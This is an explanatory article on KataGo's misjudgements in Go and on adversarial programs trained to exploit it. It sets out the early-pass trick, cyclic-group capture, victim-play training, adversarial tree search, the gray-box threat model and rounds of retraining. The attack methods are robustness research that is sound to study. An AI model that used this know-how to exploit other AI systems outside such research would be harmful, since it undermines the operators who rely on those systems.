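Husna and Müller checked KataGo's moves directly on 22 puzzles from a mathematical book on Go endgames. In each puzzle White can win by half a point, but often only one or two moves win. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. They also tested 126 positions from games in which a solver had played perfectly. These positions offered more winning moves, and the figures rose to 94% and 98%. But a game requires many correct moves in a row. When KataGo played out the won positions from these games against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of them.

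More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit step by step to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem with only one winning move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning with that move stayed below 40%, and almost all the visits went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It had given high estimates to both winning and losing moves.

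*Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, a web article by hyu2000, compares KataGo's choices with the proven best line on a 5x5 board after Black opens next to the centre. Black wins that line by only three points. KataGo agreed with most of it. At the fourth move, it preferred a different reply and rated it 1.5 points better for White, but closer study showed that Black can still win by three points. At the sixth move, it preferred a mistake until it searched for longer. The author suspects that KataGo had barely trained on such small boards.

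These errors arose where a small margin decides the game. The two that long searches failed to correct came from the book problems, which Husna and Müller describe as much harder than their other positions. The errors show that KataGo's preference between two moves it rates almost equally is weak evidence about which is better, and most differences between good opening moves are that small. They don't suggest that KataGo is often wrong by a large margin in the positions professionals usually play.

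### What professionals changed after AlphaGo

Lee told the *New York Times* after the match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the effect of that doubt in 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose a move and compared that move's estimated chance of winning with that of the professional's move. If KataGo's move had a 52% chance of winning and the professional's had 49%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

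The researchers then estimated how the scores changed from year to year, allowing for differences between players. The scores barely moved for 66 years, which the researchers had not expected, and then rose sharply after 2016.

Each game's novelty was measured by the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. The sooner that move came, the more novel the game. Novelty fell over the decades until 2016, as one would expect when a growing collection leaves fewer new sequences, and then it jumped.

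A regression connects the two trends. Before the superhuman programs arrived, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by a further 0.52, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. So professionals' novel moves still did not beat familiar ones on average, but they were no longer much worse.

Players might simply have learned the programs' moves by heart. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

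- They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the scores of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had already left every earlier game in the collection, and found an improvement there too.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and these had also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's win, so that copying a program's sequence would no longer count as novel. The jump in novelty remained.

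This evidence makes pure memorisation unlikely. It doesn't show that the programs caused the change, because every professional was exposed to the events of 2016 and the study therefore has no comparison group. The study also leaves open whether novelty produced the better scores or only rose alongside them.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) examines a different question, which is how many unsettled fights professionals keep going at once. The researchers start from KataGo's ownership predictions for a position and treat each group of stones and each contested empty area as a node in a network. They add a stone at a random point, record how the predicted ownership of each node shifts, and repeat this many times. Nodes that tend to shift together are strongly linked, and distance weakens the link. The researchers measure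 how closely the fights depend on one another by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call *strategic tension*. It is high when one move can change the fate of several groups.

They applied this measure of tension to professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. Tension rose over the period, and in games from 2016 onwards it was only slightly below the level of Leela Zero. Greater skill probably does not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls steadily as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters and losing stones. Professionals also did not copy the look of computer play. They play slightly nearer to the previous move than their predecessors did and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the engines in a mixed computer tournament did the opposite.

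The dates fit the title less well. Tension was level until 2007 and began to climb around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, though it peaked in 2016–2019. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs still needed a handicap of several stones to beat professionals, so it isn't clear why professionals would have copied their style. A change in fashion among the leading players could explain the early rise just as well.

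The two studies are compatible, but together they give a more complicated picture than either title suggests. Scores from KataGo stayed flat while tension was already growing, and both jumped after 2016. Cerioli and colleagues also cite work that found players converging on fewer patterns since the programs arrived, which can happen even as players leave the old sequences earlier than before.

### How far can KataGo grade moves?

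Both studies use KataGo's output as their measure. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) go further in *Decodable but Not Faithful* and class KataGo with exact checkers. They trained language models on explanations paired with the output of "programmatic verifiers", including KataGo and Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. They call KataGo a "dense programmatic verifier" because it returns a win rate and a score, where Lean returns only accept or reject. In their Go experiment, a classifier recovered KataGo's win-rate band, one of ten, from the model's commentary 81% of the time. This figure measures agreement with KataGo, whose win rate, unlike Lean's verdict, is an estimate that a deeper search may revise.

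Shin and colleagues' results raise the question of whether professionals improved or only grew more like KataGo. A player who chooses KataGo's move gets full marks, even if another move is better. Since 2017 professionals have trained with KataGo and similar programs. If those programs share a mistaken preference for some opening, players who learned it from them score higher, and a player from 1990 who avoided it scores lower. Excluding moves that match KataGo's choice doesn't remove this bias, because a player who has absorbed its preferences will also choose second-best moves that it rates highly.

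Most of the improvement is probably real. KataGo learned its estimates from millions of game results under the exact rule, and it could hardly beat every human player if its ranking of ordinary opening moves were mostly wrong. Isolated errors largely cancel out over 5.8 million moves. The blind spots that adversaries later exploited involve large groups that form closed rings, which hardly ever occur in the first 60 moves of a professional game. A bias could produce a false trend only if it favoured modern openings in particular and was big enough to matter.

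The effect is small, however. The average gain for familiar moves was 0.6 percentage points of estimated winning chance, and a modest shared preference for the new openings could account for some of that. KataGo's estimates also assume that KataGo, or something like it, will play both sides for the rest of the game. A sharp move that gains 2% when KataGo plays it may gain less for a person who has to find the follow-up under time pressure. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates rise through the later middle game as fights accumulate, while the tournament engines seemed to keep theirs low.

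The problem is smaller for strategic tension, because the measure doesn't rate moves as good or bad. It requires only a reasonable forecast of which points are still in doubt. Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's forecasts against games that Leela Zero, another self-play program, played to the end, scored by the Tromp-Taylor rules. The scoring is exact, but the final positions depend on Leela Zero's moves.

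Shin and colleagues' data therefore show that professional openings moved towards the moves KataGo rates highest, and that they probably became stronger. Game results could test whether the openings became stronger without relying on KataGo's evaluations. If they did, then among players who had equal ratings in 2015, those whose moves later came closest to KataGo's should have won more than half of their games against the others.

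## Can a program lose by the exact rules while holding a won position?

A program can lose a won game by passing too early. In the 5x5 example, Black led by 15 points to 10. Now put one white stone in the corner of Black's area:

```
W . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
```

The stone is dead. Black can capture it in two moves, and if White tries to run down the edge, Black can follow and capture the whole string. So Black still has a won position. But suppose Black passes because the game looks finished, and White passes too. The nine empty points on the left now reach stones of both colors, so they count for neither player. Black scores only the five stones in the third column. White scores 11, the ten points from before plus the new stone, and wins.

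The modified rule that KataGo trained on, which removes enemy stones from inside pass-alive areas, would not help Black. If Black passed every turn, White could fill the left side and capture the whole column, so the column is not pass-alive. To make it pass-alive, Black would need six more stones, five to fill the second column and one in the middle of the first. That would leave two eyes of two points each, which White could never fill. The rule would then remove the white stone before counting, and Black would have 15 points again.

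### The pass-adversary

In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program to win in this way on the full board. They call the fixed program under attack the *victim* and the program trained only to beat it the *adversary*. Their first adversary, the *pass-adversary*, started with random weights and learned by playing frozen KataGo networks that did not use search. Whenever it won more than half its games against one network, it moved on to a later one, until it reached the strongest network of the time. Training took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train that strongest network.

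The pass-adversary, using 600 visits of search per move, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network, which played without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research group to which several of the authors belonged, describes how it won. The adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no KataGo stones, but the empty points around the scattered stones don't count for KataGo. The adversary often won by more than 50 points.

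The strategy loses badly to an opponent who keeps playing. FAR AI's *Human games* records two games in which Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the pass-adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that played random legal moves and passed as soon as passing would win. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to it. The strongest network did better, but as Black it still lost 45% of its games to a program that played random moves as close to the edge as possible. These simple programs usually won because of komi, so they almost never won as Black, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour.

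### What the network got wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

KataGo correctly judged that the scattered stones were dead, and its confidence before it passed was reasonable because it could still capture them. Its mistake was passing before capturing them. The adversary could then end the game at once, so KataGo's confidence after the pass was wrong.

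A network can learn to judge these positions. The adversary's network was far smaller than KataGo's, yet it predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, and the adversary won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they were very unlike those in its self-play. If so, few game results had corrected its estimates.

A little search usually prevents the mistake. If a visit tries a pass for KataGo and then a pass for the opponent, the game ends and is scored as a loss under the exact rules. With very few visits, the search may never try the opponent's pass, because the policy head gives it a low probability.

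The adversary's win rate against a KataGo that searches also depended on how well it predicted KataGo's moves. In its own search, the adversary normally took KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's policy head. This accurately predicts a KataGo that doesn't search, but with 8 visits per move KataGo sometimes plays differently, and the adversary won only 15% of games. When the adversary instead ran KataGo's full 8-visit search to predict each reply, it won 88%. At 16 visits its win rate fell to 8% even with this exact modelling, and from 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo.

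Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman only at around 128 visits, so the pass-adversary did not beat a superhuman program.

The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), claimed a higher win rate, above 50% when KataGo searched enough to be "near-superhuman". According to a participant in a discussion named after the paper on the forum LessWrong, Wu tried to reproduce this and found that the network alone did tend to pass in the published positions, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. The participant said Wu suspected a bug in the code that runs KataGo's matches against itself. The 2023 paper gives the lower figures above and lists Wu among those who confirmed the passing weakness.

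### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players rejected the result at once. In a game between people, the players would agree after the two passes that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win by a huge margin. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes the Tromp-Taylor rules as "not widely used". In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one member wrote that the researchers had not really beaten KataGo and that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". Another pointed out that every rule set on the server includes a phase for removing dead stones.

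Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The network receives the rules as an input, so it had the information it needed. The researchers had also switched off options that make KataGo pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents. Wu told them that a few per cent of KataGo's training games used the exact rule set, or as much as 20% if one ignores small differences in the treatment of ko and suicide.

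Some critics thought the exemption for pass-alive territory excused KataGo's losses. In a November 2022 Reddit discussion, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine argued that KataGo had trained without having to capture dead stones in its own territory, and that the researchers had then tested it under rules that required this. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, answered that the exemption did not cover these games. KataGo's area was not pass-alive, because the adversary could have captured the stones around it if KataGo had passed every turn, so KataGo would have lost the same games under its training rules.

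Pelrine then asked why the adversary's corner counted, since it was not pass-alive either. Gleave explained that an area needs to be pass-alive only if it contains enemy stones to remove, and the corner had none. A single KataGo stone there, even a dead one, would have cancelled the corner's empty points, and KataGo would have won by komi. Pelrine accepted that the attack did more than exploit the rules, and he is an author of the 2023 paper.

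On LessWrong, some participants defended the pass, arguing that KataGo was built for human players and had learned to play the game they care about, even where the computer rules differ. But with a few dozen visits of search, KataGo plays on and captures the stones, which counts against this argument. If KataGo had been playing for the result a human referee would give, more search would not have changed its move, because the referee would have awarded it the game.

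Another participant made a narrower point that still holds after this test. The search avoids the early pass because the scoring rule was programmed into KataGo, which doesn't show that the network had many chances to learn that passing early can lose. One of the researchers replied that the network is trained to imitate its own search, so the search's results are also training targets. But this applies only to positions that come up in training, and the researchers themselves say that these did not.

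Posting on Reddit as icosaplex, Wu called the work "good/interesting research" but objected to describing KataGo at 64 visits as near-superhuman, a criticism that had little to do with rule sets. He argued that 64 visits may be enough in positions like those of self-play, but that there is no reason to expect the same strength in very different positions. He added that such gaps also turn up in ordinary games. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo badly misjudged many lines of Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a complicated opening, and KataGo handles it only because people added selected variations to its training by hand. The LessWrong participant who relayed Wu's tests also reported that the passing attack did not trouble Wu, because it arises only in artificial positions and search almost completely removes it.

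The Go players are right that the adversary did not outplay KataGo and that the games don't show KataGo misjudging which stones were alive. But KataGo still lost the game it was set to play, as the researchers say, through a blunder it could have avoided without weakening its position. The blunder matters little to someone who analyses games with thousands of visits, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding how far to trust the network alone, because the value head predicted an almost certain win at the moment KataGo lost.

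The dispute arose because exact rules can differ from the game people mean to play. Scoring the board as it stands nearly always gives the same winner as first removing the stones both players agree are dead, because players can capture those stones before they pass. The two methods can give different winners when a player passes before capturing them.

Other exact rules could have prevented this result by giving KataGo another chance to capture the stones. Two examples are the cleanup phases in KataGo's territory scoring and Tromp and Taylor's option of continuing play after two passes unless the players agree.

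### Forbidding the early pass

Wang and colleagues repaired the weakness by adding a fixed rule to KataGo's code, without changing the network. The repaired program may pass only if it has no legal moves outside its own *pass-alive territory*. Only the player's pass-alive groups, which Benson's algorithm identifies, border this territory, and at most one point in it is not next to such a group. An opponent cannot live there, because living takes two eyes, and a point next to one of the owner's stones can't be a secure eye for the opponent. The repair also forbids KataGo to play inside its own pass-alive territory, because it might otherwise fill its eyes when it could no longer pass.

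The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program and all 1,600 in a further test. This confirms that it had been winning only through the early pass.

The repair made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play. The repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, but the combined results suggest a loss of about 30 Elo points. The repaired program also keeps playing long after the result is clear, which they say frustrates human opponents.

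Sometimes it is right to pass while legal moves remain. In a *seki*, two groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses stones, so neither should play there. Wang and colleagues show a game in which KataGo, as Black, has only a seki left to play. The original program passes and wins by 8.5 points. The repaired one is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki, loses its stones there, and loses the game by 25.5 points. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions consistently, and it beat the repaired program but lost to the original. Like the scoring rule, the passing rule was exact but differed from what its designers wanted.

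The researchers trained a second adversary from scratch against the repaired program. It beat both the original and repaired versions by capturing large groups, without the passing trick. When its first games appeared at the end of November 2022, a member of the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread, who thought the original paper had mostly deserved its harsh reception, called the new one "a redemption story".

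## How did a weak adversary beat KataGo?

The second adversary, which learned by playing the repaired KataGo, wins by capturing a *cyclic group*, a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. Wang and colleagues call the program the *cyclic-adversary*. It gets KataGo to build the ring, surrounds the ring from outside, and then captures all of it at once. Here is a simplified version of the last step, with KataGo playing Black and the rest of the board left out:

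```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W * B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The 16 black stones form the ring, and eight white stones fill all but one point of the space inside it. The empty point, marked with an asterisk, is the last liberty of both the ring and the white stones inside. If White plays there, White captures the ring and controls the whole 5x5 block. If Black plays there first, Black captures the eight stones and keeps the block, so this one move changes the score margin by 50 points. In real games the rings are usually larger and the race to fill liberties takes longer, but an amateur can still follow it.

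### The attacker's access

In this threat model, the attacker plays complete games of Go against the victim, with ordinary moves and passes, and the exact rule decides who wins. Some other attacks assume the attacker can do more. For example, Lan and others made KataGo play poorly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. Nobody can do that in a real game, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose an opponent's moves might as well make the opponent resign.

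Besides playing against the victim, the attacker may give the victim's network any position and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights. Wang and colleagues call this *gray-box access*. They chose this limit even though KataGo's weights are public. As a result, the method also suits attacks on a commercial program that a customer can run but not take apart. The attacker still needs the network's outputs, so a server that replies only with moves would be harder to attack this way.

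The victims also did not learn from their losses during the cyclic-adversary's roughly one million training games. A human professional who had lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game.

A version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched deeper than the victim would also beat it. Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack, so they measured the computation they used and looked for *non-transitivity*, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. An adversary that fits this pattern is probably exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

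In 2020, Gleave and others had already trained programs only to beat one fixed opponent, using simulated robots that performed below human level. At about the same time as the KataGo attack, Timbers and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of its games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Outsiders cannot run that copy, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate its strength at somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly above the best human.

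### Victim-play

In self-play, one network plays both sides, so an easily found trick tends to stop working once the network learns to counter it. Wang and colleagues replaced one side with a frozen victim, KataGo, and named the method *victim-play*. The adversary chooses its moves by search, the exact rules score the finished game, and the training updates follow KataGo's procedure. They train the adversary only on positions where it is to move, because training on the victim's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

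The adversary's network started from random weights because the threat model did not let the attacker copy KataGo's. A random start also encourages the program to explore strange strategies, whereas a copy might simply have become a better Go player. The network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and needs about 48 times less computation to evaluate a position.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, and it can't learn from losses alone which moves were better. KataGo's ownership labels help because the network can learn from them even when it loses.

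Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary on a curriculum of 28 stages with increasingly strong victims. In the first 11 stages the victims did not search, and they ranged from a small network from early in KataGo's training to the strongest network at the time. In the remaining 17 stages the adversary played the strongest network with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, doubling up to 131,072. It moved to the next stage when it won more than half of its games, or more than 75% once the victim searched. Every victim had the passing repair, so the adversary could not fall back on the early pass.

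### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

KataGo's ordinary search uses the same network for both players and assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply. An adversary that made this assumption would avoid any trap that a good player could refute. Wang and colleagues therefore used a modified search, which they call *adversarial tree search*. It follows the usual selection formula at the adversary's turns and uses the victim's network to predict the move at the victim's turns.

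Suppose the adversary can set a trap (the figures here are invented). The position is worth +0.9 to the adversary if the victim ignores the trap and −0.9 if the victim defends. The victim's policy head gives the defence a probability of 10%. An ordinary search would visit the defence more and more often, because it is the opponent's best reply, and the trap's average value would fall towards −0.9. The adversarial search follows the defence on only about one visit in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the adversary sets the trap even though it loses against correct play.

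The averages include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. This matches the adversary network's training data, which includes no positions from the victim's turn.

The pass-adversary uses two variants of this search, which differ in how they predict KataGo's replies. The *sampling* variant draws each reply from KataGo's policy head, which requires one evaluation of its network. Even without search, KataGo averages the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board. The sampling variant omits this averaging, but a version that included it did no better.

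The *recursive* variant predicts each reply by running the victim's complete search. KataGo's search is partly random, so even this prediction can be wrong, and the computation grows in proportion to the victim's visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 131,072 for the victim, a single move would take up to 79 million visits. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the cyclic-adversary with sampling, even in the stages where its victim searched heavily.

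The choice between sampling and recursive search made a large difference for the pass-adversary at 8 visits. It mattered less for the finished cyclic-adversary, which won so often with sampling that recursive search brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits. Recursive search did help an earlier, weaker version of the cyclic-adversary.

Even a rough simulation of the victim's search can help. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, found five games in which the adversary reached a winning position against KataGo playing with a million visits, then lost it through a mistake. When the adversary simulated only 10 visits of the victim's search, it avoided two of the five mistakes. It avoided three with 100 simulated visits and all five with 100,000.

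### How the adversary arrived at the ring

The researchers didn't know that Go programs misjudge rings until the adversary had learned to build them. To find out how it learned this, they took games at intervals of about a tenth of its training, and an expert player looked for patterns in them.

Early in training, the adversary beat the small early network by capturing groups whose liberties the network had miscounted. The expert could not find a consistent strategy in these games. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat much stronger networks that did not search. It let KataGo build one huge group with few liberties, and scattered around that group kos and stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. The game often ended when KataGo filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected, and the adversary then captured the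 whole group. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not.

This strategy did worse against the small early network than the adversary's first attempts had. The researchers suspect that the early network also failed to detect the trap. But when far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The strategy also won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

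From about 270 million steps, the adversary mainly used rings, but until nearly 500 million steps it kept losing to victims that used search. The expert attributed this to timing. In the early ring games, the capture often followed within a move or two of KataGo's last chance to escape, so KataGo could detect the trap by searching slightly ahead. Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, the traps that worked had at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture. Towards the end of its training, the adversary learned to set traps with longer delays.

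One of the researchers recalled in the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's 2023 summary of its work, that the team doubted the method would work again after the passing repair. They considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because some of their processors were idle. A few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

### The course of a game

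Pelrine analysed a typical win move by move. KataGo played Black with the passing repair and 1,600 visits per move. A slightly earlier version of the adversary played White with 600 visits per move.

- **Moves 1 to 9.** The adversary opens badly. By move 9, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **Move 20.** The adversary begins a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines, near the edge, and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this makes later moves in the centre easier, because KataGo is so strong there that it ignores several of them.
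- **Move 74.** The adversary starts to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have looped around the small group and connected with themselves.
- **Move 189.** The adversary plays the move that makes the ring impossible to save. Until then KataGo had several simple ways to rescue it and would still have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for a few months might have found one.

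The game went on for another 109 moves. According to FAR AI's *Game analysis*, the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In most such games, KataGo's value head estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured, which is usually too late to save it. KataGo makes two separate errors in these games. It first fails to defend the ring while it can, and its estimate then stays high for several moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

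In some games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings repeatedly. In one example from FAR AI, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and the two sides were fighting a ko. KataGo put its chance of winning at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, and above 99% on move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again on move 266, rose to 99% on move 268, and fell below 1% on move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. A position's true value changes only when a player makes a mistake, so if all six estimates had been right, the players would have made five game-losing mistakes in 24 moves. The adversary's own estimates typically change much more slowly and are less confident. Its network is far smaller, but it had trained on games of this kind.

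Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had built a ring, or all but one stone of a ring. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the ring. Some of these failures came from the sampling search, which predicted that KataGo would not defend and so put off the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. Those moves might mean that KataGo detected the danger, but players also make such moves to finish off a game they are winning easily.

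### The win rates

Wang and colleagues tested the strongest version of the adversary, with 600 visits per move, against the strongest KataGo network of the time.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing repair | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |

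KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, so these results avoid the main objection to the pass-adversary, that it could not beat a KataGo that searched properly. This adversary also did at least as well against KataGo without the passing repair, so it wasn't exploiting that repair. It still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits.

The adversary usually either captures a large group or gives up almost the entire board in a failed attempt. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

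Results on other board sizes confirm that the ring is responsible. The adversary also trained on boards as small as 7x7, but it sets up rings, and beats KataGo with 8,192 visits, only on boards of 12x12 and larger. The simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves along the edge, rarely beat the repaired KataGo, even when KataGo plays without search.

Against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Looking further ahead than that didn't help and may have hurt it.

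Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, which Wang and colleagues put at 14.0% of the computation used to train KataGo. They calculated KataGo's total as a minimum, so the true share may be smaller. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. The adversary played only 1.01 million training games to KataGo's 56.6 million, but its games took a lot of computation because the victim searched heavily in the later stages of training.

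Fourteen per cent is a small share mainly because KataGo had trained for so long. Wu's 2019 version, which had already beaten ELF OpenGo, took only 513 days of computation on the same kind of processor, less than a quarter of what the adversary used. With that much computation, the researchers could have trained a superhuman Go program from scratch. The win rates alone therefore can't show whether the adversary found a weakness or learned to play better Go. The evidence that it found a weakness comes from its games against people.

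These figures apply to KataGo as it was in 2022. The project started training its networks on ring positions that December, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new adversaries that beat the retrained networks.

### The adversary against amateurs

Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the pass-adversary, also won both his games against the strongest cyclic-adversary, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to FAR AI.

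The researchers then put the adversary on KGS, a public Go server, under the name Adversary0. In a month it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank, even though it had beaten a version of KataGo that no professional could expect to beat. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks above that.

The researchers acknowledge one flaw in the test. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and in these games it used KataGo's network to predict the humans' moves. It might have played better with a good model of each person. The researchers doubt that this would have made much difference, because an adversary trained against one KataGo network often does poorly even against another KataGo network. Gleave told Scientific American that the adversaries are "still pretty weak" and that the team beats them fairly easily.

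### Pelrine's games

A person has carried out the ring attack, so it does not depend on predicting KataGo's exact moves. Pelrine, who is one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, learned it by studying the adversary's game records. Vice says he won by using another program's suggestions, which could mean that he had help while playing, but FAR AI states that he had no computer assistance beyond this earlier study.

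He first sets up a small group and lures the program into surrounding it. He then surrounds the resulting ring and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine tried the attack on KGS under ordinary playing conditions against JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot running a customised version of KataGo. It was the strongest bot available there at the time, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games are too few to measure his win rate precisely, and the true figure could be as low as about 70%, but even a top professional would normally expect to lose to such a program nearly every time.

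Pelrine then gave the same bot handicaps of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. The nine stones made the attack slightly harder to begin, because the bot's stones surrounded his inside group from the start. By move 141 he had a ring of his own stones around the bot's, with so many gaps that the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group on move 227, a loss that outweighed its nine-stone advantage.

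He also beat a version of KataGo that searched 100,000 visits per move and used a newer network, at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. By move 36 he had placed the inside group. On move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, so it could complete the ring without making a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and on move 210 KataGo resigned, when its stones in that corner could no longer be saved.

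An experienced player who had watched both the adversary and human attackers compared them in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. In this player's view, the adversary has memorised how its particular victim tends to play. Because that victim rarely punishes mistakes, the adversary often blunders several times after reaching a winning position and has to win the game again. Human attackers usually shut off every way out once they are winning, but they are less reliable earlier, when they have to build the ring without the program disturbing it by accident, because they have had far less practice at it.

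## Can the weakness be trained away?

The cyclic-adversary learned to beat one frozen network while KataGo's public training run continued. In December 2022 David Wu began including rings in that training, and KataGo gradually stopped losing to the original adversary. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved networks, and these won again. Tom Tseng and four colleagues, including Wang, Pelrine and Gleave, describe most of these contests in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (AAAI 2025) and also tried their own defences.

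### Starting games from a ring

Self-play almost never produces the rings that the adversary builds. Wu therefore wrote ring positions by hand, modelled on the adversary's strategy, and had KataGo start some self-play games from them so that the results would correct its estimates. Tseng and colleagues call this *positional adversarial training*. At first, 0.08% of the games started this way. Online players then found other rings that KataGo evaluated wrongly, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Wu added them.

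The training mostly stopped the original attack, but only after several hundred million steps. According to FAR AI, a network released in May 2023, playing without search, beat the cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. The same adversary had won every game against the strongest 2022 network, also playing without search.

Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the adversary, which means they continued its training, this time against the May 2023 network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. According to Tseng and colleagues' figures, the extra training took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work on one graphics processor), about half as many as the original training.

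### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

By December 2023 KataGo had a new network design and more than twice as much training on rings. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, replacing its victim with a newer KataGo network every week or two. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to attack, so the adversary had to specialise.

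In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training, along with positions from a different attack that tricks KataGo into giving away stones. Against a network from May 2024, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary won none of 200 games.

The researchers then further trained the adversary that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2023, this time against the May 2024 network. After only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 1,024. It builds a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the run to save computation.

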